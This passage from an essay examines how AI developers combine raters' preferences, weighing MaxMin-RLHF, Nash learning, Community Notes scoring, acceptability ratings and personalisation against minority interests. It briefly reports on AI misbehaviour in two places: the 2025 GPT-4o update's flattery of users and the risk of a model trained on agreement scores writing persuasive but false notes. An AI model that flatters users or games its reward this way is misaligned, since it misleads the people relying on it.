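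Anthropic tried something similar in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the researchers trained a model on the resulting principles. It showed less bias across nine social categories than a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and performed about as well on other tests. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respecting people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. That was a small change given how many people took part, but it concerned a minority whom the company's staff had apparently given too little attention, which is the best argument for consulting people outside the company.

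Surveys can also pick up passing moods. OpenAI reported that many teams in its earlier grant programme for public participation found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A single survey of the public therefore needs some refining, for instance by giving participants time to discuss a question or asking it again later.

### What experts correct and what they miss

Experts have the clearest advantage when most people share the same mistake. Suppose 55% of users prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. A majority of 1,001 randomly chosen users will then pick the correct answer less than 0.1% of the time. If each of three experts independently has a 70% chance of picking it, their majority will be right 78% of the time. Adding more experts would make their majority more accurate, but adding more users would make the users' majority even less accurate.

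The calculation assumes that one answer is correct. On a disputed question of values, the experts' 70% might only mean that most experts have similar politics. Educated professionals can avoid the public's passing enthusiasms and still share a bias that lasts much longer. Coyne points out that people often need to be in a certain position to foresee how a decision will harm someone in it. Someone who struggles to read may see at once that an answer about a benefits form is useless, even if a panel of lawyers would rate it highly for accuracy. A few people from each affected group may be better at spotting such harms than a panel that matches the population, because a proportional panel of 100 would contain only one member of a 1% minority.

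Coyne recommends dividing the work. People with relevant knowledge would judge whether a medical dose is correct. A sample of the community would show whether people find certain words offensive, and the company could set the chatbot's style itself. A representative panel would decide on political controversies, and its decisions would bind the company.

That last arrangement would make the process more legitimate but not necessarily safer for a minority, because a panel that accurately represents a hostile public will also be hostile. Someone must also decide which questions are political and which are factual, and how much weight each set of judgments should have in the final reward. For now the company makes these decisions, and Coyne accepts that they raise the same problem again.

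Company staff have interests of their own, as OpenAI's handling of erotica suggests. A large share of participants in its 2025 survey supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put the request off because it required more research and safeguards. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that Sam Altman announced such a feature that October, amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. By March 2026, the company was backing away from it. The model had still produced references to incest and bestiality in tests, and OpenAI was concentrating on business customers, whose revenue is more dependable. Safety and public opinion may have influenced each of these decisions, but so may the company's need for money, and users cannot vote out the people who made them.

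## Aggregation rules that give minority groups more weight

Madison wanted other safeguards besides a large republic. In *Federalist* No. 51 he wrote that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions", and he defended a constitution under which a bill had to pass two houses chosen in different ways. Every state had an equal vote in the Senate, so a majority of citizens living in a few large states could not make laws on their own. Madison had opposed that equality at the convention, but it was still a safeguard. An AI developer can also change how it combines raters' preferences. Ordinary RLHF ranks responses by Borda count, and researchers have proposed several other rules that might protect a small group better.

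### Raising the worst-off group's score

One approach is to stop maximising the average. Chakraborty and colleagues, who proved the limit on how well one reward model can fit a distinctive group, proposed a method called MaxMin-RLHF. It gives each group its own reward model and trains the system to maximise

lowest group's average score − λ × (distance from the starting model)

A group's share does not appear in this formula, so a group with 2% of the raters counts as much as one with 98%.

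To find the groups, the developer first decides how many to look for and starts with that many reward models. It matches each rater with the model that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable, refits each model to its own raters' choices, and repeats both steps until the matches stop changing. The matching requires data showing which comparisons came from the same person. In each round of the training that follows, the developer calculates every group's average score for the system's current answers, finds the lowest, and adjusts the system slightly to raise it. When a different group has the lowest score, the next rounds raise that group's score instead.

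Chakraborty and colleagues tried this on three pairs of groups simulated by GPT-4. The table shows how often each group's simulated judge preferred the trained system to the untrained one. In the last column, group 1 outnumbers group 2 by ten to one.

| Pair | Group | MaxMin | RLHF, equal groups | RLHF, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| First | 2 | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
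| Second | 1 | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second | 2 | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third | 1 | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Third | 2 | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The last column probably makes MaxMin look better than it is, because the researchers seem to have trained its reward models on data from equal numbers of raters in each group. Compared with RLHF on equal groups, group 2 gained 8, 2 and 3 points with MaxMin. With only 50 test prompts, gains of that size could be due to chance.

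Both groups did better under MaxMin in all three tests, so the results show little about how much the majority can lose under the rule. Suppose one answer is worth 10 points to 98% of people and 1 point to the other 2%, while a second answer is worth 2 points to everybody. Without the starting-model penalty, MaxMin always gives the second answer, which gains the 2% one point each but lowers the average from 9.82 points to 2.

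It is also hard to identify the worst-off group, because comparisons establish only the gaps between scores. Adding 100 to all of one group's scores would fit the data equally well, but that group would then never have the lowest average. Chakraborty and colleagues' procedure compares the averages directly. A developer could instead measure how much each group's score has risen since training began, but any choice of measure partly determines whom the system serves.

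Choosing the number of groups is just as difficult. The experiments had two groups, and the procedure had sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds. But real raters divide along several lines at once. A developer that looks for two groups will probably place the followers of a small religion inside one of them, where the average hides their views. If it looks for 200, a few careless or malicious raters could form a group, and the developer would then train the whole system to please them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) looks for a small set of reward functions that together account for the raters' conflicting judgments, without assigning raters to groups. A separate system is then trained on each reward function, but it remains unclear which system each user should talk to.

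Madison trusted ordinary voting to defeat a minority faction, and he might have objected that MaxMin removes that defence. If the group with the lowest score consists of people who resent respectful answers about someone else's religion, MaxMin trains the system to satisfy them.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the single score altogether. They train a preference model, which takes two responses at once and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then define a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy, meaning a probability for every possible response, and draws a response from it. A player's payoff is the chance that a random person prefers their response. The developer looks for the policy

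π* = the π for which the lowest value of P(π beats π′), over all rivals π′, is as high as possible

A player who copies the opponent wins half the time, so no rival can beat π* more than half the time. The game is therefore at a Nash equilibrium when both players use π*. In practice, Munos and colleagues train the system against a blend of its current and original versions and use the preference model's estimates as the reward.

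Nash learning differs most from RLHF when majority preferences form a cycle. In an example adapted from the Nash learning paper, 32% of people always prefer B to A, 34% always prefer A to C, and 34% always prefer C to B. Everyone chooses at random in the other comparisons, so about two-thirds of the population prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. Without a penalty for departing from the starting model, RLHF always gives A, because its Borda count is barely the highest. If the 32% became 34% and the other two groups 33% each, RLHF would always give B. Nash learning gives A and B 34% of the time each and C 32%, and the same population change moves each figure by only one or two percentage points. Nicholas Miller valued cycles because they give losers another chance, but under Nash learning every group gets some answers it likes straight away.

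In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest that varying the answers to controversial questions may be fairer, because any single answer leaves out something that matters to one side. A user who asks once still sees only one answer. They also mention voting rules that pick several winners, which a chatbot could list in one response.

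Nash learning does nothing for the minority when a stable majority prefers one answer. Suppose there are two answers and 60% of people prefer A. Against a rival that always gives A, a system that gives A with probability p wins with probability

0.5 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p)

This is below one half unless p is 1, so the system gives A every time if nothing pulls it towards its starting model. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves the general rule that Nash learning settles on a single response exactly when a majority prefers that response to each of the others. If no response has that support and there are no ties, Nash learning mixes at least three responses.

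Nash learning can leave a minority worse off than RLHF would. In the earlier example, where 55% of raters rank A first and 45% rank it last, Borda count chooses B, which nobody ranks last. Nash learning always chooses A, because the same 55% prefer it to both other options.

Liu, Long and colleagues are more hopeful, because they also prove that as the number of responses grows, it becomes very unlikely that any one response beats all the others. But their model draws every rater's ranking from the same random process, so it has no lasting groups. The result therefore gives little reason for hope on a subject where the same 60% of raters agree every time.

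A penalty for departing from the starting model makes the outcome less one-sided. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that it also ensures the game has only one equilibrium. In the 60–40 case, A's chance of winning is always 0.1 higher than B's. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the final odds of A are e^(0.1/λ). At λ = 0.1, A makes up 73% of the answers, compared with 98% under RLHF. This comparison is slightly unfair to RLHF because the game's payoffs are probabilities and RLHF's are scores, so the same λ keeps the game's result closer to the starting model. At λ = 0.025, Nash learning also gives A 98% of the time.

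The method has a clearer advantage in average welfare. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most about β/2 when β is large, the best guarantee possible with one comparison per person. The proof uses the fact that no rival, including the policy with the highest average utility, beats the Nash policy more than half the time. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the Nash policy's average utility therefore can't be too far below the highest, and the bound is the largest possible ratio between the two. At β = 4.6, the method guarantees 43% of the best achievable average utility, compared with 18% for RLHF without a penalty. The bound also holds with a starting-model penalty and however the developer samples the comparisons. But it concerns only the average, so Nash learning can still leave a 40% minority with nothing.

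### Requiring agreement between opposed groups

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses a rule closer to Madison's two houses. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original scoring method, which predicts each rating, 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, as

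predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, i_u is how lenient the rater is, and i_n is the helpfulness of the note. The last term, the rater's viewpoint f_u times the note's slant f_n, is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The program estimates viewpoints from which raters agree with each other, without labels for left or right. The fit penalises large values of μ, i_u and i_n five times as heavily as large viewpoints and slants, so it attributes as much of the ratings as possible to viewpoint and the rest to the note. In the 2022 version, a note needed an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear.

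Suppose 90% of raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10% have −1, and that μ and leniency add up to 0.3 for everyone.

| Note | i_n | f_n | Rating from the 90% | Rating from the 10% | Average | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | No |
| Shared | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes |

An ordinary average would favour the partisan note, but the scoring rule favours the one that both sides like, even though one side has nine times as many raters. The example assumes that zero on the viewpoint scale lies halfway between the two sides. In a lopsided pool, the penalty on large viewpoint values can move zero towards the majority, which biases i_n towards the majority's taste.

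Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter (now X), compared these notes with ones that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. In a survey of Twitter users, the notes chosen by the new method did about 3 percentage points better among Democrats and about 10 points better among Republicans. Still, nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

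The rule protects only groups that differ along the scale it has learned. In 2022 it used a single scale, because a second barely improved its predictions. If raters at both ends of that scale enjoy an insulting remark about a small religion, the remark will score well regardless of what the religion's followers think. The 2022 version also ignored raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of all raters. A group that often disagreed with both ends of the scale could therefore lose its vote entirely.

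The rule's most visible drawback is that it leaves most notes undecided. *Community Notes* (2025) compared the fifteen languages with more than 1,000 notes each and found that, on average, 10.9% of notes reached the status "helpful" and about 86% never received a verdict. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the helpful share had broadly declined since May 2024. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes about politics and health were more likely to disappear than others.

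Disagreement is only part of the reason notes remain undecided. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than 10 ratings, effectively the minimum for display. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) adds that volunteers concentrate on a small share of the content. Yet even among human-written notes with at least 10 ratings or a verdict, about 80% remain undecided. Some of those are presumably mediocre, but *Request a Note* (2025) found that notes on political posts tend to get lower helpfulness ratings, so the rule probably leads to the fewest displayed notes on the most divisive topics.

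X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to give some reply. If no answer about a religious dispute wins agreement from both sides, the developer must fall back on a refusal, the starting model's usual answer or a rule its staff have written, any of which may favour one side.

### Training language models to write for both sides

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed using the score to train language models. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a note, the Community Notes formula would use those predictions to estimate i_n, and the language model would be trained to write notes that raise this estimate. They warned that a model might learn to write notes that persuade both sides but are false, or notes in a bland style they call "optimally inoffensive". To reduce blandness, they suggested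 also rewarding notes that try a new style or angle.

X has since put part of this idea into practice. Since September 2025, it has let AI systems propose notes, which people still rate. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, describe the largest of these systems, the Community Writer. It uses two versions of Grok, including one called CN Grok that X trained further using Community Notes data. Each version drafts up to three notes, and a smaller model trained on past ratings and verdicts picks the best. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that reached helpful status, while using 22% of volunteers' ratings. Training on Community Notes data is not necessarily the same as rewarding a model for i_n, but the Community Writer is at least a working system that learns from agreement between opposed raters.

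Language models seem to be good at this kind of writing. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test on X, raters on the left, on the right and in between all rated AI-written notes higher than human-written ones. High ratings don't rule out the persuasive errors that worry Li and colleagues, because the same raters would have to notice them.

### Asking which answers are acceptable

A pairwise comparison always produces a winner, even if the rater would have been content with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead showed 20 Malaysians prompts on sensitive local subjects, with three AI-written responses to each, and asked whether each response was acceptable. Participants could accept all three or none. The paper also gives the year of Malaysia's independence as an example of a question with more than one acceptable answer, since "1957" is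 right for the Federation of Malaya and "1963" is right for the wider country that also took in Sabah and Sarawak.

Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), more than one response was acceptable to at least two of the three people, so a developer that kept only the most popular response would have discarded another with majority support. For 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for most popular, so the choice between them would have been arbitrary.

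Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each judgment were independent and had a 65% chance of being "acceptable", about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support. The 79% figure therefore shows that people accept many answers, not that they share a hidden consensus on particular ones. Their written reasons are better evidence of whether they do. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three people accepted some practical advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

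A developer could use ratings of acceptability by treating every widely accepted response as good enough. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, but 90% accept both. RLHF with a weak KL penalty would nearly eliminate B. Under this rule, both responses would earn the same reward, so training would not push B out. People who prefer B would still get it some of the time, and the developer would not have to measure how strongly they prefer it.

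This rule protects minority tastes that the majority tolerates. It does not help when most people reject the minority's answer, or when they accept one that the minority cannot accept. If 90% of raters find a joke about a religion acceptable and the 10% who follow the religion do not, the joke passes easily. The developer could require acceptance from every group, but then it would have to choose the groups, as with MaxMin, and any group could block an answer. Chua and colleagues did not train a model, so how well the rule would work in practice is unknown.

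### Giving different users different answers

A chatbot can answer two people differently, whereas a legislature has to pass one law for everyone. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should tailor answers to each user. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, the system can give each person what they prefer. It could learn a user's preferences from earlier conversations, or the developer could store a small set of adjustments for each user. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised writing and prediction, but these gains don't show how well minorities fare.

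For many of the losses that large rater pools cause, this is the best remedy available. The system could tell the low-income student about the Pell Grant without telling a richer classmate. It could explain the benefits form in small steps to an adult with poor literacy, even if they did not know such an answer was possible. But it would first have to recognise the need. Gârbacea acknowledges that the system could infer people's health, finances or politics from harmless-looking preferences, and that it might trap them in their existing opinions. The flattery of the 2025 GPT-4o update also shows how badly a system can go wrong when it learns to please each user.

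The main objection is that some behaviour has to be the same for everyone. When a system gives a user the false medical claims they want, or hateful material about their neighbours, other people also bear the consequences. Outsiders would also find it harder to hold a company to account for a system that behaves differently with every user. Gârbacea proposes personalising within limits. Tone, length and technical level can vary freely, value-laden subjects need safeguards, and common standards must govern accuracy, safety and harm to other people.

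That division is sensible, but it doesn't settle the hardest disputes. Raters disagree about whether a joke about a religion harms its followers, for example, and someone has to decide for all users. Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and rules that people can challenge. Personalisation shrinks the area in which a majority can impose its taste, much as religious toleration spares citizens from voting on one church for all, but people must still decide collectively where toleration ends.

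### What companies are known to use

Developers have hardly moved away from the standard method, at least publicly. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google relied mainly on RLHF, and in June 2026 Halpern and colleagues still described fitting a single reward model to pooled comparisons as standard practice. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a variant built on Meta's chatbot. It combines three reward models, one trained on experts' comparisons, one on safety, and one on whether users gave an answer a "Love" reaction. This is not a version of MaxMin, because each model covers a different quality rather than a different group of people, and all users' reactions are pooled.

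No company seems to have said that it trains a general-purpose chatbot with MaxMin, Nash learning or ratings of acceptability. Some products already offer mild personalisation, such as ChatGPT's settings for a friendlier style. Scoring that requires agreement across viewpoints has spread furthest, since Meta, YouTube and TikTok have adopted or tested programs like Community Notes. CN Grok is the clearest known case of a deployed model trained on data from such a program. It writes short notes on posts, and volunteers vote on the notes before X shows them to everyone.
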